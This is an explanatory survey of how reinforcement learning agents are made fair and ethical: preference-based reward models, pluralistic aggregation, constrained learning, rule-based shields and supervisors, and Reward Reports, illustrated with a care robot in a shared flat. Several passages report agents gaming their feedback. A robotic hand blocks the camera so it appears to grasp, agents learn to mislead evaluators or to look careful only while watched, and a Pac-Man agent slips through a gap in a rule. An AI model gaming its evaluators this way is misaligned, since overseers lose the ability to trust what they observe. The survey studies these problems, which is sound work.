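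Metz and colleagues describe earlier work by Jeon and colleagues that treats all of these kinds of feedback as choices. Someone who demonstrates a task has chosen one of the possible ways to do it, and someone who pushes the arm aside has chosen the new movement over the old one. In principle, an agent can therefore learn a single reward from several kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) tried this with six kinds, using feedback generated by a program instead of people. It reports that learning from several kinds together can work well but needs further study.

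### From comparisons to a reward

Most systems use comparisons. Casper and colleagues describe a three-step procedure in which designers collect people's judgements of the agent's behaviour, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the policy to score well on that model. The reward model replaces a hand-written reward.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each option has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

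P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The chance that the person prefers B has the same denominator, with e^(r_B) on top. Dividing the first chance by the second leaves e^(r_A − r_B), and taking logarithms gives

r_A − r_B = ln [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)]

The gap in reward is therefore the logarithm of the odds. If people prefer A in three comparisons out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If they split evenly, the gap is 0.

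A robot also needs scores for behaviour that nobody has judged, so designers train a neural network to produce them. For each comparison, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the option the person chose. The loss is 0.11 when P is 0.9 and 2.30 when P is 0.1. Reducing the total loss moves the scores towards values that make people's real choices likely. The agent then learns from these scores as it would from any other reward. With language models, designers usually also subtract a penalty when the agent moves far from its starting policy.

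### Learning from ordinary behaviour

An agent can also learn acceptable conduct from records of people who have never seen it. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) propose that designers reward a supermarket robot only for doing the shopping. The robot would use records of how people behave to learn to help a lost child or report a wet floor. Recordings of people doing exactly the robot's task are scarce, but it is easier to record people shopping, jogging or wandering about. Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to do, so conduct that people share across many different goals should reflect common norms.

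Their method, ethics shaping, first estimates from the records how likely people are to take each action in each situation, then compares these probabilities with the agent's own. The agent loses reward for an action that people hardly ever take if it takes that action more often than they do, and gains reward for an action that people take very often if it takes that action less often. In all other cases the reward stays the same, so the agent is free to do its task in ways that people would not.

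The size of the change is a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the robot meets Ada in the corridor and pushes past her with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2, while people push past with probability 0.05 and wait with 0.95. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95) ≈ 1.91

With the constant at 1, pushing past costs the robot 1.91 points and waiting earns it 1.91.

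Wu and Lin tested the method in three simulations. In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares with 16 babies in it, five of them crying. It earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses a point for each earlier step. There are 48,620 shortest routes, and all earn the same reward, however many babies the robot runs over. The simulated people walked at random, but 95% of the time they avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to them. With ethics shaping, the robot ran over fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned the task about as fast as before. It even comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because they responded only to babies beside them, while the robot learned to plan routes past more of them.

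In *Driving and Avoiding*, a car loses points for collisions and gains a few for staying in its lane, while injured cats lie on the road. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats the car hit, with no significant change in collisions or total reward. In *Driving and Rescuing*, elderly people with dementia are caught in traffic, and the car picks them up by driving to where they stand. With ethics shaping, the car rescued many more of them but earned a slightly lower reward.

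Wu and Lin programmed the norms into the simulated people, so the agent could learn only those norms. Records of real people would be messier, and the method would copy bad priorities as readily as good ones. In the second test, for example, the simulated drivers put sparing a cat ahead of avoiding a crash, which few passengers would want.

Gaps in the records also create a fairness problem. In a situation missing from the records, the formula gives every action the same probability, so the agent normally gets neither a penalty nor a bonus. Few people live with someone who walks with a frame, so the records would contain the least guidance for some of the situations in which Ada most needs it.

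### When people disagree

Ethics shaping suits conduct that nearly everyone agrees on. But suppose 100 people compare two ways of serving a meal. In A, the robot clears the table as soon as the plates are empty, and in B, it waits until someone asks. If 80 choose A and 20 choose B, the pooled odds are 4 to 1, and the reward model learns a gap of ln 4, about 1.39, in favour of A.

The gap would be the same whether all 100 people mildly preferred A and each picked it four times out of five, or 80 people always wanted A and 20 always wanted B. Clearing the table at once suits everybody fairly well in the first case, but in the second a fifth of the people get what they object to at every meal. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases, and an agent that maximises the reward will choose A every time.

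Keeping the agent close to its starting policy helps only if the penalty for moving away from it is heavy. If the agent starts by choosing A and B equally often, the best policy has odds of e^(1.39/β) in favour of A, where β is the weight of the penalty. These odds are 4 to 1 when β is 1, the same as among the people, but about a million to 1 when β is 0.1.

Pooling would do little harm if the 20 people had simply made mistakes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It estimates the right answers and each person's reliability together, and uses the reliability scores to set how strongly the judgements affect training. This improved the models' performance, but a person with unusual views can look unreliable.

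Separating mistakes from real disagreements takes more data than designers usually collect. In the hate-speech data that *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines, three people judged each post. When they split two to one, the dissenter may have had a different idea of what is offensive or may have misread the post. Misreading is a less likely explanation among experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who tested mental-health chatbots disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile.

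It helps to check whether a person's answers are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistent answers in two language-model datasets leaned in one direction, so they did not cancel out. For 18.6% of the prompts, removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on what was harmful. A robot could ask Ada to make the same comparison on different days. If she chose B each time, her disagreement with Ben would probably not be a slip.

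Even when people answer consistently, the losing option may still be acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the question of what pooled judgements measure when several responses are acceptable. All 100 people might be content with either way of serving the meal, yet the reward model would still steer the agent away from B.

### Learning separate rewards

If the differences are real, the designer can learn a reward for each group and decide openly how to combine them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short for some groups. The minimum shortfall is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences and for groups with a smaller share of the data.

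They also measured the effect on language models, using GPT-4 to simulate the human judges. When two groups with different tastes were equally large, a single reward model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than chance, while accuracy for the first group was 71.6%.

Their remedy starts by estimating which people belong in the same group. The designer fixes the number of groups and gives each a reward model. The procedure assigns every person to the group whose model best fits their answers, retrains each model on its members' answers, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The policy then learns by the max-min rule, in which each update raises the score of the group that is currently worst off.

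In a test with 60 simulated people from two groups, the procedure assigned everyone to the correct group after four rounds. On one set of preferences, judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 57.5% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. For a model trained on a single reward, from data in which the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. With groups of equal size, the figures for the single reward were 56% and 52%.

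These results are encouraging, but the test of the sorting procedure used two groups of equal size. A minority of one in eleven would probably be harder to find. In another experiment, the majority wanted cheerful film reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short ones and didn't care about tone. The max-min model wrote reviews that were both cheerful and short, which suited both groups. But no single temperature would suit both Ada and Ben if she wants the room at 22 °C and he wants it at 18 °C.

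Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, consider conflicts in which a compromise exists but pooling people's preferences hides it. Suppose half the people value A at 1, B at 1/2 and C at 0, and the other half value C at 1, B at 1/2 and A at 0. In the pooled data, the two options in any pair are preferred equally often, so the reward model gives all three the same score. An agent trained on that model may well choose A or C, which half the people value at 0. If each group's rewards are modeled separately, both the max-min rule and the Nash rule, which maximizes the product of the groups' values, select B.

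Zhong and colleagues assume that the designer knows which party gave each answer. Their method learns all the parties' rewards together, assuming that the parties care about the same few features and differ only in how they weight them. Answers from one party therefore help to estimate the rewards of the others. The method also rates each policy by the least favourable rewards consistent with the data, so it does not choose a policy just because its rewards were overestimated.

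They tested it in a small simulation with 24 parties, nine actions and no robots or language models. Its policies came closer to the best possible Nash score than those of the pooled methods, which stayed well below that score however many comparisons the parties supplied. Learning each party's reward entirely separately improved with more data but remained less accurate than their method.

In the flat, the robot could record who answered by recognising Ada's and Ben's voices, but this would somewhat reduce their privacy. A maker that removes names from the records protects the residents but no longer knows who gave each answer. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses this situation and notes that most methods still treat disagreement as noise around one shared reward.

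Separate rewards raise another difficulty because comparisons show what each person prefers but not how much it matters to them compared with anyone else. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who answers more consistently appears to care more. If Ben picks the same option nine times out of ten, the gap between his rewards for the two options is ln 9, or 2.20. If Ada picks hers six times out of ten because she has trouble seeing the screen, her gap is 0.41. Simply adding their rewards would count Ben's preference more than five times as heavily as Ada's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes models with a separate number for how closely each person's choices follow their preferences. But nobody can tell from Ada's choices alone whether she has a weak preference or a strong one that she expresses inconsistently.

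The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of a person's rewards changes none of their predicted choices. Zhong and colleagues fix the constant and acknowledge that another value might lead to a different policy. Suppose B in their example is worth 0.4 to each party instead of 1/2. The Nash rule then selects B, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 is greater than 1 × 0 = 0. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, nobody's preferences change, but the rule selects A, because 2 × 1 = 2 is greater than 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96.

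### Three people and one thermostat

Learning from people is harder in a shared room than in text, because a language model can give each user a different answer, but everyone in the room gets the same temperature. In *FaiR-IoT*, Elmalaki (2021) simulated a house with three occupants who slept, exercised and went out at different times. A standard index predicted each person's comfort from the temperature, their activity and their clothing, on a scale from −3 (very cold) to 3 (very hot), so nobody had to answer questions.

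Each occupant has an agent that learns which setting suits them during each activity. A second agent adjusts how often the first one acts and how long it waits before judging the result, since some people notice a change sooner than others. A mediator agent then takes a weighted average of the three preferred settings. If the occupants want 20, 22 and 24 °C, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give 22 °C, and weights of 0, 0 and 1 give 24 °C.

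When its reward depended only on overall comfort, the mediator settled after about 3,000 rounds on giving all the weight to the third occupant. Elmalaki attributes this to that person spending the most time at home. In Ada and Ben's flat, the same reward would favour Ada, who is home all week, whereas the reward for completed requests favoured Ben.

Elmalaki then made half of the mediator's reward depend on fairness, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the occupants' average weights divided by their mean). The coefficient is 0 when the averages are equal and about 1.73 when one of three people always has all the weight. With this term, the mediator kept switching between six combinations of weights, giving different people priority at different times. The coefficient improved by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about thirtyfold, much more than the factor of 1.5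 reported in Gajane and colleagues' survey. Overall comfort no longer reached its maximum. In a separate comparison, the adaptive system scored 41.7% better than a thermostat fixed at 70 °F (about 21 °C) and 58.96% better than one fixed at 76 °F (about 24 °C).

The fairness term equalises influence over the thermostat, not comfort. It counts the weight a person receives whether or not they are at home, so Ben could use up part of his share while he is at work. The simulation also left out differences of age and sex, which is a serious omission if one occupant is 82. Elmalaki used simulated people partly because the pandemic prevented experiments with real ones.

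A system that asks people what they want must allow for exaggeration. If the robot averages Ada's preferred 22 °C and Ben's 18 °C, it sets the thermostat to 20 °C, but Ben can get 18 °C by claiming to prefer 14 °C. Zhong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly, and they cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that methods like theirs can reward people for answering dishonestly.

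*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes settling such conflicts by argumentation, in which each reason for or against an action has a strength that other reasons can raise or lower. Ada's poor circulation, for instance, could strengthen the case for a warmer room. The paper considers letting a language model choose between the users instead, but warns that the model could invent facts or reproduce biases from its training, and that its decisions would not be transparent.

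### Who gives the feedback and what they cannot judge

Even a careful combination of preferences leaves out people whom nobody asked. Casper and colleagues report that about half of the people who judged answers for OpenAI's language models came from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. OpenAI also selected people partly for their agreement with its researchers. If the maker of a home robot recruited in the same way, people of Ada's age would have little influence on how the robot behaves when it arrives. The residents' own feedback could correct this later, but visitors and carers would probably still have no say.

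Liu (2023), in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argues that a balanced and diverse group of judges can counteract bias in an agent's training. This seems right, but it also depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose that older judges all prefer B and everyone else prefers A. Raising the number of older judges from 2 to 10 in every 100 shrinks the pooled reward gap between A and B from 3.89 to 2.20, but the agent still chooses A every time. Liu acknowledges that reconciling fundamentally conflicting feedback remains an open question. Reuel and Ma also list fairness in learning from human feedback as a research gap.

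The judges may also miss what matters. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using the judgements of people who saw only flat images. The hand instead learned to move between the viewer and the object, because in the images this looked the same as reaching for it. Similarly, Ada might approve of a tidy living room without knowing that the robot had pushed everything under the sofa.

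Unfairness is especially easy to miss. Someone who watches recordings of single deliveries can tell whether the robot was careful, but not that Ada waits three times as long as Ben. To teach an agent to share its help fairly, designers would have to show people something like a week of service to both residents.

More time does not always help people spot mistakes. In a study that Casper and colleagues cite, people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a language model. Agents can also learn to mislead people, because they earn reward for winning approval and not for being right. Language models trained this way can sound confident when they are wrong, and a robot might learn to look careful while someone is watching. Casper and colleagues think better methods could deal with people's restricted view, but they regard difficult tasks and misleading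 behaviour as fundamental limits. Developers must either avoid these limits by not using human feedback or offset them with other safety measures, in their view.

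## Limiting the agent by explicit rules

Explicit rules are one such safety measure. Suppose the robot is carrying Ben's laundry while Ada is crossing the corridor with her frame, and it can either push past her or go round through the kitchen. An agent that only maximises reward will push past Ada if the gain outweighs the penalty. A rule against pushing past people removes that option, whatever the gain. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) repeats a simple example of an act that should be ruled out in this way: a robot in charge of buying something should never decide to steal it.

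People can also read a rule before the robot arrives. Ada can object that "stay out of the bathroom while the door is closed" needs an exception for falls, and anyone with the log can check whether the robot complied. Trained behaviour is much harder to examine. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that training with penalties does not guarantee good conduct or explain why a policy complies, and that a small change in the values requires retraining the agent from scratch. When an agent has learned from human feedback, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) write in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, the only available justification for a decision is that it maximised the reward.

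### Keeping violations under a limit

Suppose the short route past Ada earns 10 and involves one violation, while the detour earns 7 and involves none. In a constrained decision problem, the agent maximises its expected return while keeping the expected number of violations under a limit d:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the return from one run, C is the number of violations in that run, and E stands for the average over many runs. If d is 0.5 violations per trip, the best policy takes the short route half the time, and its average return is 8.5. If d is 0, the best policy always takes the detour, and its return is 7.

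A common way to learn such a policy is to charge the agent a price λ for each violation and to adjust the price after every round of training:

λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d)

Ĉ is the average number of violations in the latest round, and η is a small step size. The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, but never drops below zero. With d at 0.5, the penalty in the corridor should settle around 3, where the two routes are equally attractive.

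Because the limit applies to an average, a robot can meet it by behaving perfectly on most days and terribly on a few. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) measured this in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers food and materials. In one test, killing a harmless creature counted as a violation, and an agent with no ethical training killed one in 95% of games. The paper compared the constrained method with several others, including a fixed penalty and an objective that scores every game separately. That objective counts the agent's reward almost in full if it kills no more than one creature in a game, and hardly at all if it kills more.

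The methods were indistinguishable in average return and average violations. But among agents with similar returns, the one with the fixed penalty killed more than one creature in 13.8% of games, the constrained one in 1.3% and the one with a budget for each game in 0.4%. The gap between the last two was wider in a test that allowed eight units of wood per game, where the constrained agent exceeded the limit by more than one unit in 55% of games and the agent with the per-game budget did so in 10%. This test was less reliable because one training run collapsed.

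Designers faced the same choice with the coin toss between Ada and Ben, which was fair only on average. Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one game doesn't undo harm in another, so limits on averages suit things like power consumption better than injuries.

### Removing forbidden actions

A filter, which researchers also call a shield, acts each time the agent chooses an action. The agent observes its surroundings and lists the actions open to it. The filter deletes those that break a rule, and the policy picks the best remaining action. If the filter deletes "push past Ada", the agent cannot choose that action, whether it values it at 10 or at 10,000.

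The rest of the agent still has to work with the actions the filter allows. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, simulated a robot that delivers packages across a river with two bridges. A neural network estimated the risk of pushing someone into the water and blocked risky moves. The network was trained with a person on the left bridge. When Dargasz moved the person to the right bridge, it failed to detect the danger, and the robot pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 test runs.

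Retraining the filter stopped the pushing, but the robot completed only 586 of the 1,000 deliveries. It kept trying to use the bridge that the filter had closed, and wandered into the water. Once Dargasz also retrained the delivery policy with the new filter in place, the robot completed every delivery without pushing anyone.

A filter also does little to prevent neglect. A robot that drives past Ada after she has fallen has taken no forbidden action. Dargasz therefore treats rescue as a task with its own trained policy, which takes control when someone is in the water.

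### A supervisor that reasons about obligations

Rules for a home need exceptions, and a simple list of forbidden actions has none. The normative supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues built works out at every step which rules apply:

1. The supervisor receives the current situation and the list of possible actions.
2. A translator turns both into logical statements.
3. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules, works out which actions are forbidden or obligatory.
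4. The supervisor passes the compliant actions to the policy, which picks the one it values most.
5. If no action complies, the supervisor selects the least bad one, and the program saves a report of the violation.

The prover uses defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a conclusion. One rule might keep the robot out of Ada's bedroom at night, while a stronger one requires it to go in when she calls for help. The supervisor also needs rules about which movements count as which actions. The robot's controls have no command called "enter the bedroom", so a rule must specify that driving forward from the doorway counts as entering.

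Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts for extra points. Their "vegan" rule forbade eating ghosts. Over 100 games without the supervisor, an agent trained to hunt ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game. With the supervisor, and without retraining, the same agent ate none and won 92% of its games instead of 87%. Its score fell from 1,504 to about 1,212 because it no longer earned the 200 points for each ghost.

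Later work has extended the method. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the supervisor during training to decide when the agent deserves a penalty, and reports that this works whatever the size of the penalty. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) handles obligations that depend on time and duties that arise only after a violation, such as a duty to warn Ada about the glass the robot has just broken. But *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) notes that the existing methods can't accommodate every system of norms.

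### Making violations unprofitable

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave the choice of actions to the agent and design what they call an ethical environment, in which the best-paid policy is also an ethical one. The agent's reward becomes

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

R₀ is the ordinary reward for the task. R_N is negative when the agent breaks a norm, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. The designer has to find a large enough weight w.

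In the corridor, a violation scores −1, multiplied by a weight w, so the short route is worth 10 − w and the detour is worth 7. The detour is worth more when 7 > 10 − w, so w must exceed 3. If w is exactly 3, the routes are worth the same and the agent may learn either.

Their own example is a game in which litter blocks an agent's way. It can throw the litter at another agent, move it without hitting anyone, or take the time to carry it to a bin. The values of the three policies at the start of the game are:

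| Policy | Task | Norms | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw litter at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Move litter without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Carry litter to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

An agent using ordinary Q-learning learned to use the bin when the weight was 0.71. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also proved that a suitable weight exists whenever at least one policy obeys all the norms and is as praiseworthy as possible. They did this by raising the weight until an ethical policy beats every unethical one. Their algorithm finds the weight by comparing the policies that are each best for some weight, so the designer needs a model of the environment before the agent starts learning.

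The guarantee therefore holds only for the environment in the model. If someone moves a chair and the detour now earns 5, the weight must exceed 5, and a robot trained with a weight of 4 would do better by pushing past Ada. Uncertainty also raises the required weight. If the short route led to a violation only one time in ten, because Ada sometimes steps out too late for the robot to stop, the average penalty would be 0.1w and the weight would have to exceed 30.

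Dargasz found the same sensitivity in the bridge simulation. Moving the place where people fell into the river raised the calculated weight from 1.95 to 2.2. An agent trained on the old layout rescued 61 of 791 people in the new one. After recalculation and retraining, it rescued all 817 who needed help.

Giving ethics strict priority can also be too restrictive. In another of Dargasz's tests, someone was in the water but in no danger of drowning, and the robot could have delivered its package on the way to the rescue by taking a slightly longer route. Both the agent with the ethical weight and the one with separate rules went straight to the person. Dargasz suggests that the longer route would probably have been morally permissible too.

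Weights work less well when the aim is a compromise. Suppose serving only Ben gives him 10 and Ada nothing, serving only Ada does the reverse, and sharing gives them 4 each because the robot loses time switching. With equal weights, serving only one person scores 5 and sharing scores 4. With unequal weights, sharing still scores 4 and serving the person with the larger weight scores more than 5, so no weighting selects sharing. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) describes this general limit of adding up weighted objectives. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead keeps a separate return for each objective, so that the trade-offs stay visible.

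Weights remain useful where people can rank their values. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the method to several values at once. Their example is an autonomous vehicle that learns to respect safety, comfort and achievement, and behaves differently depending on how those values are ranked.

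### How far the tests are from homes and clinics

Research of this kind typically uses examples such as mazes and bridges. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning agents published before 4 January 2024. The reviewers selected 62 papers from 605 search results, though they give the number as 48 elsewhere. Most of the papers didn't state an ethical theory, so the reviewers inferred one. They assigned about a dozen papers each to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, to deontology, which judges them by rules, and to values supplied by human experts. Only four fell under virtue ethics. These tallies are rough, because the reviewers counted a paper as consequentialist if it didn't explicitly encode rules or norms.

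The test environments included foraging games, grids with forbidden squares, vegan Pac-Man and the litter game. Only two papers used what the reviewers call moderately sophisticated simulations, one of electricity grids and the other of financial markets. One example, though, concerned patients' consent to treatment. Research teams rarely used the same test, and they generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethics, so it is hard to tell from the results which method is better.

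The Pac-Man agent has at most five actions and receives the exact position of every ghost in a maze of 20 by 11 squares. A home robot has to find Ada in a camera image and judge whether she is asleep, and a treatment assistant has to infer a patient's condition from incomplete records. The tests show that the mechanisms work when someone supplies the facts, but provide almost no evidence about agents that have to work out the facts for themselves.

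### Conflicts, concepts and perception

Critics object that rules conflict. Rankings and exceptions can settle a conflict, but somebody has to choose them. Dargasz's robot learned its ranking from a simulated moral judge that put rescuing people above not pushing them off the bridge. In 1,000 runs, the robot rescued 536 of the 537 people who fell into the water. In all 17 cases where the duties conflicted, it pushed someone off the bridge to reach the person in the water. The ranking ignored how likely either person was to drown, and Dargasz leaves open when a change in those odds should reverse the ranking.

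When every action breaks a rule, the Pac-Man supervisor uses a cruder method, scoring each action by the number of rules it satisfies minus the number it violates. In the flat, this could rank bumping into Ada above an action that both makes a noise at night and scratches the floor, because bumping into her breaks one rule instead of two. To prevent this, a designer would have to add some measure of how serious each violation is, which brings back the weighing that rules were supposed to avoid.

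Still, duties conflict whether or not anyone writes them down, and a written ranking at least lets Ada and Ben see and debate it. Knoks and Slavkovik raise a deeper problem for rewards. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to save a drowning child has done the right thing but still owes the friend an apology. The promise remains a distinct kind of reason, but a reward adds it into one total with everything else. A supervisor's violation report preserves a little of this distinction because it records the situation in which a rule was overridden.

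Rules also need concepts, such as "harm" and "humiliation", that sensors don't supply, so designers substitute something measurable. In one of Singh and colleagues' tests, killing a hostile creature more than five squares away counted as disproportionate force. An agent that shot back at a distant archer would break this rule, and they concede that it captures distance and not threat. In a home, designers can use the rule "never touch a person with more than a set force", but not yet "never humiliate anyone". Knoks and Slavkovik observe that choosing a set of norms gives a clear test of compliance, but it is far from obvious that compliance amounts to morality. This seems to me a reason to claim less for rules, not to abandon them, because a limit on force can prevent injuries even if it captures only part of what harm means.

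A filter is also limited by what the agent perceives. In a version of Pac-Man that forbade eating the blue ghost but no other, the agent could still eat it by swallowing a power pellet, which makes ghosts edible, at the same moment. The ghost hadn't been edible before then, so the rule didn't apply. The agent ate only about one blue ghost per 100 games. Neufeld and colleagues studied the violation reports and added a rule that kept Pac-Man away from four risky places. The violations stopped, but the average score fell from 1,414 to 1,336.

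Designers can respond to mistakes in this way only if they find out about them. A game records every ghost eaten, but if the robot's camera doesn't recognise Ada behind her frame, the filter lets the robot through and the log shows no violation. The maker would have to look for such cases in other ways, such as asking Ada or testing the robot with people who use walking frames.

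## Making developers and operators answer for the agent

Much of an agent's fairness depends on people's decisions, such as whether to test the robot with people who use walking frames. Suppose the maker sells the same robot, with the same policy, to two households. In one, both residents are 25 and speak loudly, and the robot serves them equally. In the other, Ada waits three times as long as Ben. Because the code is identical, nobody could tell from it which household gets unfair service.

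*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) notes that voice assistants give native English speakers noticeably better service than non-native speakers. How an operator presents an agent's advice also matters. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which doctors were more likely to follow a wrong recommendation when it came with a paragraph of reasoning.

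### What the algorithm cannot settle

Before any fairness method in the earlier sections can be applied, people have to choose the task, the reward, where the agent is used and whose interests count. A Gini formula can balance Ada's return against Ben's, but it leaves out the neighbour downstairs who hears the robot at midnight unless someone has given the neighbour a return as well. A better algorithm would still optimise only for the people someone had chosen to include.

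Nashed and colleagues describe how harm can come from the model, which is the designers' description of the possible situations, actions and rewards. In their power plant example, if the designers allow only a high and a low price, customers will sometimes pay the high one when a normal price would have been best. If they treat several neighbourhoods as one, the plant will cut off more homes than necessary. But designers have a reason to simplify, because each yes-or-no fact they add doubles the number of situations, and twenty such facts give more than a million.

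Even an accurate model can do harm. A neighbourhood may have frequent shortages because the authorities neglected its infrastructure, perhaps along racial lines. A correct forecast of those shortages could then lead the plant to cut off the same people again. Nashed and colleagues add that designers often make such choices by instinct and seldom write down their reasons.

This part of the argument is convincing, but it applies less to a robot that learns from camera images. Ada's frame appears in those images whether or not a designer thought of it, although the reward still has to train the robot to steer round it carefully.

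Fairness can serve as a constraint even when an agent's model leaves out race and sex. A training procedure can compare the returns of two groups without showing the policy who belongs to which, provided that somebody records who belongs to which group. Nashed and colleagues also conclude that fairness is usually not useful as a constraint, because a well-designed model includes only facts that matter to the task and so normally leaves out race and sex. This conclusion is too strong, and they themselves warn that other facts in the model may correlate with race and sex.

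The argument still leaves a use for technical remedies. In their view, constraints are the only method that can guarantee an agent's conduct in each case, and people without technical training can understand and discuss them. But the guarantee holds only as far as the model matches the real flat, and somebody has to check that it does.

The people who make these choices should answer for the results. Suppose a care agency placed the robot with Ada. The maker could say it had tested the robot only in offices, and the agency could say it had never seen the reward. Neither could excuse itself by saying the robot learned its behaviour on its own, because they chose to let it learn from that reward in that flat. To divide the responsibility between them, Ada would need a record of who decided what, and on what evidence.

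### A report that changes with the agent

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues designed Reward Reports to provide such a record. Each report has six sections:

- **System details:** who runs the agent, since when, and whom to contact.
- **Optimization intent:** what the reward measures, what the operator watches without rewarding it, and how the agent might game the reward.
- **Institutional interface:** whom the agent affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
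- **Implementation:** how the reward, the data and the learning method work.
- **Evaluation:** what tests the designers ran, and how far the results apply to real use.
- **System maintenance:** when the operator will revise the report, which events force an early revision, and a log of every change.

For Ada's robot, the performance metric would be the number of completed requests. Each resident's waiting time could be an oversight metric, one that people monitor even though it isn't part of the reward. If Ada waited more than twice as long as Ben on average, that could trigger a revision.

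Model cards, an earlier format, describe a model at one point in time. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card after every update would still not be enough, because cards don't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it or what evidence would change their minds. An agent's effects also depend on how people and institutions respond to it. Designers can't fully know this beforehand, so a report that nobody revises would leave out much of what matters.

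One of the published examples imagines an agent that controls traffic at a motorway exit near Berkeley, California. The agent advises self-driving cars on speed and lanes so that they smooth out stop-and-go waves. Its reward at each moment is

r = v* − |v* − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − h, 0)

Here v* is the target speed of 25 metres per second, v is the actual speed of the traffic, and h is the gap in seconds between a self-driving car and the vehicle ahead. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one car follows half a second behind another, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.05 = 19.95. The formula contains nothing about which vehicles slow down or where they go instead. The log records what follows:

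| Date | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2020 | The designers draft the report from simulations. |
| 1 January 2021 | A trial on the real road begins. State officials agree to meet the cities of Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks. |
| 14 February | Results fall short of the simulation, so the designers lengthen the modelled road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain the agent. |
| 1 April | Officials report that the agent is holding back diesel vehicles. They start to track diesel traffic but leave the reward alone. |
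| 15 May | Significantly fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit. Nothing else changes. |
| 12 June | Residents of nearby Emeryville complain of noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials set up a taskforce. |

The log helped the officials trace the trucks in Emeryville back to the agent. But Emeryville was not represented at the regular meetings, and the report included the people who suffered most only after they complained. The events are invented, so they illustrate how a report should work but are not evidence that any report works that way.

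Meta's team helped the researchers with the report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. According to the report, Meta had not said how often it would retrain the chatbot, and users could directly contest its answers only by voting them down and leaving comments. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of messages and flagged about 1% as off-topic, so the feedback probably missed many bad answers. By January 2023, the log still contained no updates to the chatbot.

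Another report reconstructs the history of MovieLens, a film recommender that has run since 1997. At one stage, newcomers had to rate 15 films before getting recommendations. This took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% of newcomers never finished, so the designers replaced the requirement. A log like this can show how a technical choice kept people from using a system.

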